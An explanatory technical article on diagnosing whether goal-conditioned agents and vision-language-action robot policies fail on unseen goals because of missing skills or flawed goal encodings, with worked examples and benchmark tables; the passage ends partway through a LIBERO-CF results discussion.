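# Missing skill or entangled goal encoding: how to diagnose why a goal-conditioned agent fails on an unseen goal

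## Goal-conditioned agents and the two explanations of failure

A goal-conditioned agent takes a goal as an input alongside its observation, so one trained network can pursue many goals. The goal may be a pair of coordinates, a picture of the desired outcome or a written instruction. Such agents come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, and most general-purpose robot models are now goal-conditioned too.

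Goal-conditioned agents often fail on unseen goals, meaning goals or combinations of goal parts that were absent from training. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025) describes robot policies that can put cream cheese in a bowl and can put the bowl on top of a cabinet, but cannot put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. The agent may lack the behaviour, in which case it needs more practice or more data. Or it may have the behaviour, but its internal code for the new goal does not trigger it, in which case the fix is to change how the network represents goals. In either case, an observer sees only that the cream cheese does not reach the cabinet.

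### Policies, values and goals

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), gives the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses a set-up in which each episode starts with a state and a goal, and the goal stays fixed until the episode ends. Each goal sets a yes-or-no condition on states. For a robot arm that pushes a box, the condition is that the box lies within a small tolerance of a target position. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step where this condition does not hold. A rollout is one run of the policy, from the start until it succeeds or reaches the time limit. The success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed.

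Diagnosing a failure requires an exact definition of success. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) compares three conventions: reward for every visit to the goal, reward only for being at the goal at an exact step, and reward for arriving within a time window. It proves that the best policy can differ between the three in the same environment. In the paper's example, an agent can try to jump a river, with a low chance of success, or take a slower route over a bridge. An agent trained under one convention and tested under another may score badly even if nothing is wrong with its skills or goal encoding.

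Many of these agents also learn a value function. V(s, g) is the long-run reward the agent can expect from state s when it pursues goal g, and Q(s, a, g) is that reward if it takes action a first. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) proposed one network V(s, g; θ), with weights θ, for all goals, instead of the separate value function for each goal that earlier systems had used. In one version, the network receives the state and goal together as one input. In the other, one sub-network turns the state into a vector φ(s), another turns the goal into a vector ψ(g), and a simple operation such as the dot product combines them.

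The second version generalised to unseen goals in two tests. On a small gridworld with lava, the network learned from a random half of the possible goals and gave useful values for the other half. In a maze of four rooms, it learned only from goals in three rooms, and the resulting policy could reach goals in the fourth. The maze result depended on states and goals sharing features, and on the network having already seen the fourth room's squares as states. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) points out that this kind of generalisation relies on the network's ability to interpolate. A goal that lies among familiar ones will probably get a sensible encoding, but there is less reason to expect one for a goal far outside them.

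Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced hindsight relabelling, which replays each episode with a goal the agent reached instead of the original one. This is valid because the goal affects the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them, so a failed attempt at one goal still teaches the agent how to reach another.

In robotics, the goal is now usually a sentence. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that engineers make by fine-tuning a pretrained vision-language model to output robot actions. In the notation of Kadam and Parsa's *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a VLA takes in camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions at each moment, and most recent manipulation models return a short chunk of future actions. The instruction serves as the goal g.

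### The goal encoder and the action module

The two explanations attribute the failure to different parts of the network. The goal encoder, e, turns a goal g into a vector e(g), the goal embedding. The action module, called the action expert in some robot models, turns the state and the goal embedding into actions.

*CT-VAM* (2026), a paper on efficient robot control, calls an encoded intent exactly control-sufficient when, given that intent, the next action no longer depends on the raw instruction. This condition would make the division between goal encoder and action module clean. Schaul and colleagues' two-part network meets it by construction, since the goal enters the network only through its encoding. So do the agents in the theory of Modirshanechi and colleagues, which first learn a set of skills, each with an index z, and then use a function f to assign one skill to each goal. In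 these agents, f is the goal encoder and the skill policy is the action module.

Many real networks have no such boundary. Kadam and Parsa count π0, a widely used VLA, as a single network even though its action expert has separate weights, because the expert belongs to the same transformer and attends to the language model's tokens at every layer. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes its successor, π0.5, as working in much the same way. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 has a more distinct action module, which reads the language model's output through dedicated layers and, by default, reads the instruction's words at only every fourth layer. InternVLA-M1 is closer to the ideal, because a fixed set of tokens passes from the language model to a small action expert (*Physical AI*, 2026), but those tokens still come from a backbone that processes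 the images and the instruction together.

For a VLA, "the goal embedding" means whichever activations the experimenter chooses to treat as one. Li used the activations at the instruction's tokens in every layer except the last. These form a stack of vectors rather than a single vector, and they change at every step as the camera image changes.

### Three gaps

A short chain of inequalities separates the two explanations. It is a bookkeeping device, new here and not a result from the literature. Fix a goal g, a definition of success and a frozen policy, that is, one whose weights do not change during the test. Let S(z) be the success rate on g when the action module receives embedding z. Let Z be a declared set of permitted embeddings that includes the agent's own, e(g). Let B be the best success rate that any controller could attain with the same body, sensors and time limit. Then

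S(e(g)) ≤ max S(z) ≤ max S(z₁, z₂, …) ≤ B

where the first maximum runs over single embeddings in Z and the second over sequences of them. Each step holds for a simple reason. The agent's own embedding is one member of Z, so the best member does at least as well. A constant sequence is still a sequence. And no sequence of embeddings can beat the best possible controller. (Where the embedding shifts with the camera image, e(g) stands for the encoder's ordinary output over the whole rollout, and Z counts that output as one permitted choice.)

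The three differences are, from left to right, the encoding gap, the sequencing gap and the skill gap. A missing skill means that no permitted embedding or sequence of embeddings makes the agent produce the required behaviour, and it appears as a skill gap. An encoding failure means that the agent can produce the behaviour, but the embedding of the unseen goal does not make it do so. The simple form of this failure is the encoding gap. The sequencing gap is also an encoding failure, but in this case the agent can perform the parts and no single permitted embedding makes it perform them in order. Improving the goal's embedding will not help, but supplying subgoals, which are intermediate goals on the way to the final one, might.

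Suppose an agent acts in a gridworld of several rooms. It has four move actions and a push action, and it picks up a key by walking over it. It has learned 20 goals, including "fetch the key" and "go to the north-east room". The unseen goal is to bring the key to the north-east room within 60 steps. The door to that room is shut in one out of five rollouts, and no training goal required the agent to push a door open. Z contains the 20 training embeddings and the agent's own embedding of the new goal.

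| What steers the agent | Success rate | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Its own embedding of the new goal | 0.10 | |
| The best single embedding in Z | 0.15 | 0.05 (encoding gap) |
| The best sequence of embeddings from Z | 0.80 | 0.65 (sequencing gap) |
| The best possible controller | 1.00 | 0.20 (skill gap) |

The best single embedding is the one for "go to the north-east room", because the agent's route sometimes crosses the key. The best sequence is "fetch the key" followed by "go to the north-east room", which works whenever the door is open. Only the last 0.20 is due to a missing skill, opening doors. Someone who tried only single embeddings would have seen 0.15 against an attainable 1.00 and wrongly concluded that the agent could do almost none of the task.

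Parts of this scheme have counterparts in the theory of Modirshanechi and colleagues. They call a policy consistent at a goal g if it reaches g at least as well when aiming for g as when aiming for any other goal. If Z consists of the embeddings of all the agent's goals, consistency at g is equivalent to an encoding gap of zero. A consistent agent can still lack skill, since an agent that fails equally under every goal is also consistent. The theory also includes an extreme case of missing skill, in which the agent's skills follow different routes but all end in the same state. The agent's behaviour looks diverse, but when the reward depends on the final state, no assignment of goals to skills can make it useful.

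Nobody can try every member of Z, let alone every sequence, so an experiment yields only the best value found, and the true maximum may be higher. A successful search therefore shows that the behaviour was available, but a failed search may mean that the skill is missing or that the search was poor. Skill coverage, the extent to which the training data contains the behaviour a goal requires, is one source of evidence that does not depend on the search.

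### Which embeddings to permit

The sizes of the gaps depend on Z, so a careless choice of Z can produce almost any diagnosis. For example, if Z contains only e(g), the encoding and sequencing gaps are zero by definition, and the whole failure counts as missing skill.

The opposite error is harder to notice. Suppose Z contains every possible vector and the experimenter may change the embedding at every step. Z then probably includes one vector that makes the gridworld agent step north from where it stands, three for the other directions, and one that makes it push. An operator who has found these five can steer the agent to the key, up to the shut door, through it and into the room. The best sequence of embeddings now scores 1.00 and the skill gap disappears, although the agent has learned nothing about doors, because the operator supplies the skill by choosing each action.

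These extremes are the ends of a scale. Kadam and Parsa describe VLAs in which a high-level model passes an intermediate signal, also written z, to a low-level policy. The signal may be a subtask in words, a goal image, a path for the robot's hand or a motion command. The subtask "pick up the key" leaves the approach, the grasp and the timing to the low-level policy. A drawn path settles most of the movement in advance, so success with it mainly shows that the policy can follow paths. Success proves less about the agent as the permitted codes carry more detail and may change more often.

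An experimenter can therefore limit Z to the embeddings of training goals, or to blends of a few of them, allow only a few switches, and fix the switching rule before looking at any results. A rule that depends on the state gives more help than a timetable, so the declaration of what is permitted should include it. Li's rescue of π0 meets these standards fairly well. Success on 20 recombined tasks rose from 9% to 83% when Li gradually changed the model's internal code from that of one training task to that of another. The code changed at every step, but it followed a fixed line between the two codes at a preset speed, so nobody was steering the model. Li did shorten the schedule by hand for one of the 20 tasks. The most natural reading is that the sequencing gap is large, though the result does not rule out that a single fixed code would have worked as well.

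### Three forms of encoding failure

In the simplest case, the encoder gives the new goal the wrong embedding. It maps "open the green door" close to "open the red door", and the agent goes competently to the red door. Giving the action module a better embedding fixes the failure, which therefore shows up as an encoding gap. In the extreme case, the encoder barely responds to the new wording, so the new goal gets essentially the same embedding as an old one.

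A different fault arises when the agent encodes the right target but doesn't use that information to choose its actions. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept a tabletop scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. Across four models in the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Object, the robot still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named one in at most 13.0%. Yet a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activations, identified the newly named object with high accuracy.

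The wording of the instruction does affect these models. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9% in LIBERO-Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% in LIBERO-Goal, where different tasks share one scene layout. The drop was probably smaller in LIBERO-Object because a model can tell from the scene which object to take, so it has little need to learn to use the object's name during training.

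If the action module follows the scene regardless of the embedding it receives, no member of Z raises the success rate. The shortfall then counts toward the skill gap, even though the same robot picks up the same object in another scene. Intervening later in the network, past the point where information about the target stops having an effect, may restore the right grasp, and the failure would then count as an encoding gap. A finding of "missing skill" therefore holds only for a particular Z, at a particular place in the network, in a particular scene. In their study of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, Wulff and Cangelosi make a related distinction between representations that stay the same when the instruction changes and representations that change but are only partly used by the action expert. They add that their method shows whether language influences the action, not whether the model interprets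 the language correctly.

In the remaining form, the policy does act on the embedding for "butter", but that embedding means "whatever stands where the butter stood in training". Li calls this fault spatial overfitting. It is one case of an entangled encoding, a goal embedding that binds one part of the goal to something else, such as the scene, a location or another part of the goal. The policy still brings the right object as long as the objects keep their places. *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio* (2026) describes a set of test tasks that exposes the fault by swapping objects between positions, so that the butter stands where the chocolate pudding used to be. A policy that has memorised which name goes with which position then fails when asked for the butter, but would bring it if given the embedding for "pudding". If an experimenter found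 that embedding by search, they would correctly record an encoding gap, but could still miss that the embedding refers to a position.

### Causes that mimic both explanations

Some failures on unseen goals have little to do with either skills or goal codes, and the most common of these are failures of perception. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene, and a new goal often brings new objects or a new layout. A robot that misjudges a cup's position by a few centimetres seems unable to grasp, and one that mistakes one carton for another seems to have the wrong goal code. Running a familiar goal in the new scene is a simple check, because if the robot fails at that too, the new goal is not the problem.

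Agents that act on a learned value function are also more easily misled by estimation errors when the goal is far away. *Bilinear Value Networks* (Hong, Yang and Agrawal, 2022) uses a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.98, so each later step counts 2% less than the one before. A step towards the goal from d steps away then improves the true value by 0.98^(d − 1), which is 0.83 at ten steps and 0.018 at 200. The value at 200 steps is about −49, so a 1% estimation error, roughly 0.5, hides the difference between a good step and a bad one. At ten steps, a 1% error matters much less. The agent therefore wanders when the goal is far away but does well when given nearby subgoals, which looks just like a sequencing gap.

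When rollouts are few, chance alone can produce any of these gaps. Li ran each task ten times. A task with a true success rate of one half will produce two successes or fewer in about one of every eighteen such batches, so single-task figures deserve little weight. The overall jump from 9% to 83% rests on 200 rollouts per condition and is far too large to be luck. Searching over embeddings makes chance gaps more likely, because the search picks the highest score. If the gridworld figures had come from 100 rollouts per embedding, and all 21 embeddings had a true success rate of 0.10, the best would still have scored about 0.16 on average. The encoding gap of 0.05 in the table would then be indistinguishable from noise until someone tested the best-scoring embedding again on fresh rollouts.

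## Checking whether the required behaviour is in the training data

Without running the agent again, an experimenter can check the training data for examples of the behaviour that a failed goal requires. If there are none, a missing skill is the likely explanation, whereas many examples make an encoding failure more plausible.

The experimenter first breaks the failed goal into behaviours, such as opening a drawer, grasping a cup and setting it down inside. They then search the training data for each behaviour and record the starting state of every example, including the object positions, the arm's pose, what the gripper held and what the agent had just done. They compare these states with the ones in which the agent would need the behaviour to reach the new goal. Those states can come from a person's demonstration of the new goal or from the agent's failed rollouts, which show where it stalls.

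The search has to cover what happened in the training episodes as well as the names of the training goals. In the previous section's gridworld, no training goal required pushing a door open. But an agent that learns by trial and error may have pushed one open by accident on its way to the key, and hindsight relabelling can turn such accidents into useful training examples.

### Three levels of coverage

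Whether the training data contains the required behaviour depends on how finely the experimenter defines that behaviour. At the motion level, the data only has to contain the motion, such as grasping. At the object level, it has to contain the motion applied to the relevant object, such as grasping a mug. At the start-state level, it has to contain grasps of a mug that begin from states like those where the agent would have to grasp it to reach the new goal.

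Suppose a robot fails to take a mug out of a cupboard. Its training data contains 50,000 grasps, including 400 of mugs, so the data covers the goal at the motion and object levels. But in all 400 mug grasps, the mug stood on an open table and the gripper came down from above. In the cupboard, a shelf blocks that approach, so the gripper has to come in from the front. No training example starts from a state like this, so the data doesn't cover the goal at the start-state level. An engineer who stopped at the object level would conclude that the data covered the task and might needlessly try to repair the goal encoder.

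The start states missing from the training data are often those where one behaviour begins just after another ends. For example, if every demonstration of closing a drawer starts with an empty gripper in a rest position, the data does not include closing the drawer just after putting something in it.

No two states are exactly alike, so a strict enough standard for a match could rule out every unseen goal at the start-state level. One way to choose a tolerance is to run a familiar goal from starting states increasingly far from the training examples and record the distance at which the agent starts to fail.

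### Withholding a combination on purpose

Researchers who generate their own training data don't have to search it for the required behaviour. They can include two parts of a task separately and withhold every example that combines them. This held-out-combination split guarantees that the training data covers both parts. Li's 20 recombined tasks in the libero-ood benchmark follow this pattern.

The guarantee covers only the parts that the designer thought to list, and withholding a combination can make its parts rarer too. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) therefore measures how much training and test data differ in the frequencies of the parts and, separately, in the frequencies of their combinations. On SCAN, a set of text commands for a simple agent, accuracy depended strongly on the difference in combinations. Some splits had low accuracy even though their combinations differed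 little, but in those splits the parts differed more than usual.

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, which extends SCAN to a grid world with coloured objects. A network receives a description of the grid and a command such as "walk to the red small circle", and must produce the whole sequence of steps, turns, pushes and pulls. The answer is correct only if every action matches. The training set contains more than 300,000 demonstrations, and a single trained network is tested on several different combinations withheld from training.

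| Withheld from training | What the training set still contains | Correct sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random split) | All commands, in other grid layouts | 97.69% |
| Pushing a square of size 3 | 7,656 examples of pulling that square; pushes of other objects of its size | 92.52% |
| A red square as the target | Red circles and cylinders, squares of other colours, red squares in the background | 23.51% |
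| "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 68,700 examples of "pull" and 66,229 of "while spinning" | 22.70% |
| A target to the south-west | Targets in every other direction | 0.00% |

The parts are present in every row, yet accuracy ranges from 0% to over 92%, so coverage of the parts is weak evidence that a network can combine them. The red-square accuracy also varies widely, with a standard deviation of 21.82 points over three training runs.

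In the south-west test, the goal passes at the motion and object levels but fails at the start-state level. The network had learned to walk west and to walk south, and to reach the same kinds of object in other directions. But the demonstrations always travel horizontally first and then vertically. With south-western targets withheld, they never included a turn from west to south, because every walk west either ended at the target or led into a turn north. Ruis and colleagues found that the agent usually walked all the way west, or all the way south, and then failed to turn towards the target. It ended in the target's row or column 63.10% of the time.

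They also looked at the network's attention weights, which show how much weight it gives each grid cell. On the south-west test, the network attended to the correct cell, which suggests that it had identified the target but couldn't produce the route. When the withheld combination was a colour and a shape, many errors began earlier, when the network had to identify the target. In the test that withheld the phrase "yellow square", it attended most to the target in only 0.08% of the episodes it got wrong. The same network seems to have failed one test because it lacked a behaviour and another because it misread the goal. However, attention weights are only indirect evidence of what a network uses.

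An operator could test the first diagnosis by stopping the agent at the corner, turning it to face east as at the start of an episode, and repeating the command. The rest of the route would then be familiar, since the target would lie due south. If the agent finished, it would show that it can walk the second leg, but the test would have skipped the part of the route it could not manage.

Two other papers from 2020 made little progress on the south-west test. *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) presented its network as the only one to show any generalisation there. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* (2020) lists that network's score as 5.73% and its own model's as 0.16%.

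### Searching real data by similarity

Labels in large robot datasets rarely name every behaviour in a recording, so a search for "close the drawer" can miss a drawer that someone closed while tidying a kitchen. *STRAP* (Memmel, Berg and colleagues, 2024) searches the camera images instead. The method was designed to find extra training data for a new task, but its matches can also help check whether the required behaviour is already in the dataset.

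The method needs a few demonstrations of the new task. It cuts each one into chunks wherever the robot's hand slows almost to a stop, as it does between picking something up and carrying it away. DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, turns each camera frame into a vector of features. Subsequence dynamic time warping then finds the stretch of a training recording that best matches each chunk, even if the motion there was faster or slower.

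Let C(i, j) be the distance between frame i of the chunk and frame j of the recording. Let D(i, j) be the lowest total cost of aligning the first i frames of the chunk with a stretch of the recording that ends at frame j. Then

D(i, j) = C(i, j) + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

The three options in the brackets let the alignment advance in the chunk, in the recording or in both. The algorithm sets D(1, j) = C(1, j), so the matching stretch can begin anywhere in the recording, and it ends where D is lowest for the chunk's last frame. In a toy example, a single number describes each frame. If the chunk is 1, 3, 4 and the recording is 5, 1, 3, 3, 4, 0, the algorithm finds the stretch 1, 3, 3, 4 with a total difference of zero, because it can match the chunk's one 3 to both 3s in the slower recording.

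Memmel and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the task of putting a mug in a drawer and closing the drawer. In one recording, a robot puts a mug on top of the drawer. In another, it closes one drawer and opens a different one. Both recordings contain useful pieces, but a search for whole recordings that resemble the new task might miss them.

The method always returns a best match, however poor, so an experimenter who uses it as an audit has to decide how close a match must be to count as coverage. They can calibrate this cut-off on behaviours they know to be in the data and others they know to be absent. The features are chosen to ignore lighting, texture and small changes in an object's appearance, which helps to match one mug with another. But it is hard to tell from images alone how hard a gripper squeezes, so two grasps may match although only one of them would hold a wet glass.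 The method also assumes that the new demonstrations and the training data come from the same kind of robot.

### The air fryer in π0.7's training data

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a VLA that can do several tasks for which its developer, Physical Intelligence, collected no robot data. It can wipe a pair of headphones with a cloth, spin a desk fan and press down the plunger of a French press. With step-by-step spoken guidance, it can also load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The paper describes such abilities as emergent. To keep the tests fair, the team excluded from training all recordings its models had produced during generalisation tests. The team acknowledges that similar kitchen appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets.

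Ai and colleagues concede that they can't say for certain which tasks the model has seen, because related skills may be in the data under another label or may have occurred by chance during another task. They report success rates of 60% to 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot, and often above 90% on seen tasks. If some of the "unseen" tasks have close counterparts in the data, truly new tasks may be harder than these figures suggest.

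Physical Intelligence searched its training data by hand for air fryers. Its *π0.7* (2026), the web post that accompanied the paper, reports two episodes, recorded in a home, in which a robot closes an air fryer, and footage of a different robot arm from DROID, an open-source dataset. The company considers these episodes quite different from what its robot did in the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees, because in the DROID clip the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and places a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task.

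Much of this disagreement is about the level of coverage. At the object level, the data contains the main steps of opening the drawer, putting something in and pushing it shut. At the start-state level, the search found no close match, since the fullest example involves another arm and another object. The company is therefore right that the model had to adapt what it had seen, and The Decoder is right that it did not have to invent the sequence. The model got only part of the way with the bare instruction but did much better with spoken steps, so most of the behaviour was evidently available, but the instruction alone was not enough to produce it.

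The same paper shows that a gap at the start-state level need not mean a missing skill. The training data included no laundry folding on the UR5e, a heavy industrial arm, but the model folded shirts with a pair of them in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators, who had also never folded shirts on that robot, succeeded in 80.6%. The model used a vertical grasp, which suits the larger arms better than the tilted approach people often used on the smaller robot that supplied the folding data. An auditor looking for folding on a UR5e would have found none and might have predicted failure.

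### Removing the suspected source

Even a close match in the data doesn't prove that the agent learned the behaviour from it. A stronger test is to remove the suspected source, retrain the agent and measure how much performance falls.

*Open X-Embodiment* (2023), which pooled data from many robots, tested its model RT-2-X on a Google robot, using skills that were absent from that robot's own data but present in Bridge, a dataset from a different robot. When the researchers retrained the model without Bridge, success on these skills fell, which suggests that Bridge was a source of them. But success may have fallen simply because the model had less training data.

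To control for the amount of data, Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of the data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. On a set of short unseen tasks, the version trained without the varied data did significantly worse than both the other version and the full model, so the kind of data mattered as well as the amount. The experiment does not show which data any particular skill came from, because the varied 20% contained many behaviours. To find out what the air-fryer episodes contributed, the team would have to remove them and retrain. The paper reports no such run, and retraining a model with five billion parameters would take a lot of compute to answer one question.

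Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. *TUCO* (2026), which uses them to select simulated demonstrations for robot training, sets out the standard formula. Let θ₀ be the trained weights, ℓ(z; θ) the training loss on example z, and f the measure of performance that the experimenter cares about. The influence of z on f is

Ψ = −∇f(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ₀)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The last factor gives the direction in which example z pulls the weights, H⁻¹ adjusts for how firmly the rest of the data holds them in place, and the first factor converts the resulting shift into a change in performance. Deleting one example out of n changes f by about −Ψ/n. The formula assumes a smooth loss and a small change, so it becomes less reliable as the amount of deleted data grows.

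This check is harder for robots because a policy is trained to predict the demonstrator's next action, but its success depends on a long chain of actions, and at test time there is no correct action to compare with. *CUPID* (2025) calls this an objective mismatch. A demonstration may improve the policy's predictions without helping it succeed, so *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) measures each demonstration's influence on expected return, which is the average total reward per rollout. This method needs only one saved copy of the policy, whereas an earlier one compared successful and failed rollouts from several copies.

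Retraining and influence functions explain success better than failure. If the agent never achieves the failed goal, removing data can't lower its success rate, and influence functions can't reveal a behaviour that no training example contains. The experimenter can still apply both methods to parts of the goal. If the mug robot can lift mugs from a table, for instance, retraining it without the mug demonstrations would show whether that ability depends on them or carries over from other objects.

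An agent may not have learned a behaviour even if it is in the training data. In *Open X-Embodiment*, a version of RT-2-X with 55 billion parameters did significantly better on the skills from Bridge than one with 5 billion. Memmel and colleagues note that policies trained on many tasks often do worse on any one of them than a specialist does, because some parts of the data interfere with others. Before assuming that the agent has learned a behaviour, an experimenter should run the training goals that contain it. If the agent can't close the drawer when "close the drawer" is the whole instruction, then thousands of drawer examples in its training data are not evidence that the encoding of the new goal is at fault.

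## Scoring what the agent attempts apart from what it completes

A success rate treats all failures alike. A robot that drops the right cup and a robot that successfully picks up the wrong one both score zero. To separate these cases, the experimenter records which target the agent goes for in each rollout and, separately, whether it completes the task on that target. The experimenter needs to define in advance what counts as going for a target, such as touching it before any other object.

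### The four outcomes

| | Finishes | Does not finish |
|---|---|---|
| Goes for the requested target | Success | Points to a missing skill |
| Goes for another target | Points to an encoding failure | Fits either cause |

If the agent goes to the right target but fails the task, the goal seems to have directed it correctly, so the fault is more likely in the grasping, carrying or placing that follows. If it completes the task on the wrong target, it can do that kind of task in that scene, so the goal more likely failed to direct it. If it fails at the wrong target, both faults may be present, or neither if the agent misread the scene. Runs in which the agent stands still or wanders need a separate count.

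*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of breakdown for π0.5 on a real robot arm. In most scenes, the model received 20 demonstrations of one task and one of each of two others. In a scene that tested unfamiliar objects, the two other tasks had no demonstrations. The researchers then gave each instruction ten times. The table shows four of the instructions that had a single demonstration, so these goals were rare in training but not strictly unseen.

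| Instruction | Went for the requested target | Finished | Went for another target | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup on the left | 2 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Pick up the Fanta | 9 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Pick up the Pringles | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Put the cup in the basket | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the scene held three identical cups, and the robot had practised picking up the middle one. It went for the middle cup eight times and picked it up every time. It could probably also lift the same cup from slightly further left, so the failure more likely comes from the goal encoding. In the Pringles scene, the practised object was a roll of tape. The robot usually reached the Pringles tin but seldom picked it up, which suggests a missing skill.

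When an agent competently pursues the wrong target, this is stronger evidence that it has the skill for the requested task if the two tasks need similar movements. If the robot had picked up the tape when told to pick up the Pringles, that would have been weak evidence that it could handle a tin.

The success rate is the share of runs that go for the requested target multiplied by the finishing rate, which is the share of those runs that complete the task. For the Fanta, that is 9/10 × 6/9 = 6/10. The finishing rate is informative only when compared with the rate for a familiar goal. The robot finished 8 of 10 attempts at the well-practised Coke can, which has the same shape as the Fanta can, so finishing 6 of 9 attempts at the Fanta is unremarkable. It finished all 10 attempts at the tape but only 2 of 8 at the Pringles. Even this comparison can mislead, because an agent may go for the requested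 target mainly when the layout makes the task easy.

### Approaching and finishing in INT-ACT

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, a paper by a different group, built a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks around this distinction. Most of the tasks in INT-ACT, as they call it, ask the robot to put one object on another. Besides the original tasks of an older benchmark, there are ten categories of variation in three groups:

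- **Objects:** the object to be moved, the destination or both are absent from the fine-tuning data, or two familiar objects appear in an unfamiliar relation, such as a carrot on a sponge.
- **Language:** the instruction uses a rarer verb, adds a negation about an irrelevant object, or describes the object by its appearance.
- **Vision and language together:** the scene contains distracting objects, the instruction requires common sense, or both.

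Fang and colleagues counted an attempt as "intention correct" if the gripper came within 5 cm of the right object at any moment. This score depends only on the object to be picked up, so an attempt still counted if the robot then carried the object to the wrong place. They also recorded whether the robot grasped the object and whether it completed the task, over 72 episodes per task.

They report that most of the policies built on vision-language models scored 80% to 100% on intention, while their success rates fell drastically. On average, a version of π0 trained only on the benchmark's own robot dataset, BridgeV2, reached the right object in 89.5% of episodes and completed the task in 48.9%. For Magma, another VLA, the averages were 85.4% and 21.6%. However, across the original tasks and the ten categories, 13 of the 44 intention scores for four such policies were below 80%. SpatialVLA,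 one of the four, reached the right object in only 17.7% of episodes when both objects were unfamiliar.

In the original scenes, moving towards the right object is weak evidence for Fang and colleagues' inference that these policies understand what to do and that the bottleneck is control. Those scenes held only the object to be moved and its destination, so a policy that ignored the instruction and reached for whatever looked graspable could score close to 100%. Octo Base, a smaller policy not built on a vision-language model, came near the right object in 74.7% of episodes on the original tasks but completed only 8.3%.

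Intention scores fell sharply when the scene contained a plausible wrong object. With both distractors and common-sense wording, the four policies reached the right object in only 39% to 56% of episodes. In one such task, the instruction called the carrot a rabbit's favourite vegetable, and a toy bunny stood nearby. In another, an orange stood near the orange juice. The robots often moved the wrong object in both tasks. PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0 is built, could solve the carrot puzzle when asked directly, so the model had the knowledge before robot training, but the robot did not reliably act on it afterwards.

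The finishing rates also don't fit well with the idea that unfamiliar goals expose a lack of control. The last column of the next table shows these rates, calculated as success divided by intention, for the BridgeV2-only version of π0.

| Variation | Reached the right object | Completed the task | Finishing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original tasks) | 100% | 68.1% | 68% |
| Unfamiliar object to move | 91.3% | 66.3% | 73% |
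| Unfamiliar destination | 99.2% | 44.2% | 45% |
| Both unfamiliar | 91.3% | 75.7% | 83% |
| Distractors | 84.7% | 25.2% | 30% |
| Distractors and common-sense wording | 55.0% | 14.7% | 27% |

The finishing rate was highest when both objects were unfamiliar. The rows contain different tasks, so some of this variation reflects how easy particular objects are to handle. Fang and colleagues found that grasping depended more on the object than on whether it was familiar. The policies generally grasped a Coke can, which is absent from BridgeV2, more often than a carrot, which is common there. The gap between approaching and finishing already exists on the original tasks. The π0 version with extra pretraining on robot data reached the right cube in every stacking episode and grasped it in 86%, but completed the stack in only 26%.

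Rewording the instructions gives the best evidence that control alone is not to blame. When the instruction described an object by its appearance, such as "purple object" instead of "eggplant", the BridgeV2-only π0 still reached the right object 99% of the time, but its grasp rate fell from 87.5% to 69.1% and its success rate from 79.9% to 61.5%. The pretrained π0 and Magma showed similar drops in grasping. Both wordings required the same movement, and the policy performed it more often under the familiar one. At least part of this loss is therefore an encoding failure, even though these runs would fall in the cell of the four-outcome table that suggests a missing skill.

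The destination affected grasping too. Some grasp rates varied by up to 40% between destinations when the object stayed the same, even though the robot grasps the object before placing it. Fang and colleagues attribute this to a brittle connection between high-level planning and low-level action. An entangled encoding would have this effect, because its code for "grasp the carrot" depends on where the carrot is to go. But a new destination also changes the camera image, so the fault could be in perception.

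### Competent runs at the wrong target in LIBERO-CF

A more demanding test places the requested object next to one that the robot has practised with. LIBERO-CF, the simulated benchmark that accompanies *When Vision Overrides Language*, keeps the scene layouts of the LIBERO training tasks and gives the robot a different instruction that is also feasible there. It has four suites:

- **CF-Spatial** (15 tasks) requests objects that were only part of the background in training.
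- **CF-Object** (10 tasks) requests a different object from the usual one.
- **CF-Long** (10 tasks) contains tasks with several steps and new targets.
- **CF-OOD** (15 tasks) requests objects that did not appear in fine-tuning.

The grounding rate is the share of runs in which the gripper touches the requested object, and the success rate is the share that complete the requested task. Fang and colleagues also computed both rates for the original training task, so the results show when the agent competently pursues the wrong target. They ran each task 50 times, and the table gives averages over the four suites.

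| Model | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Touched the trained object | Completed the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

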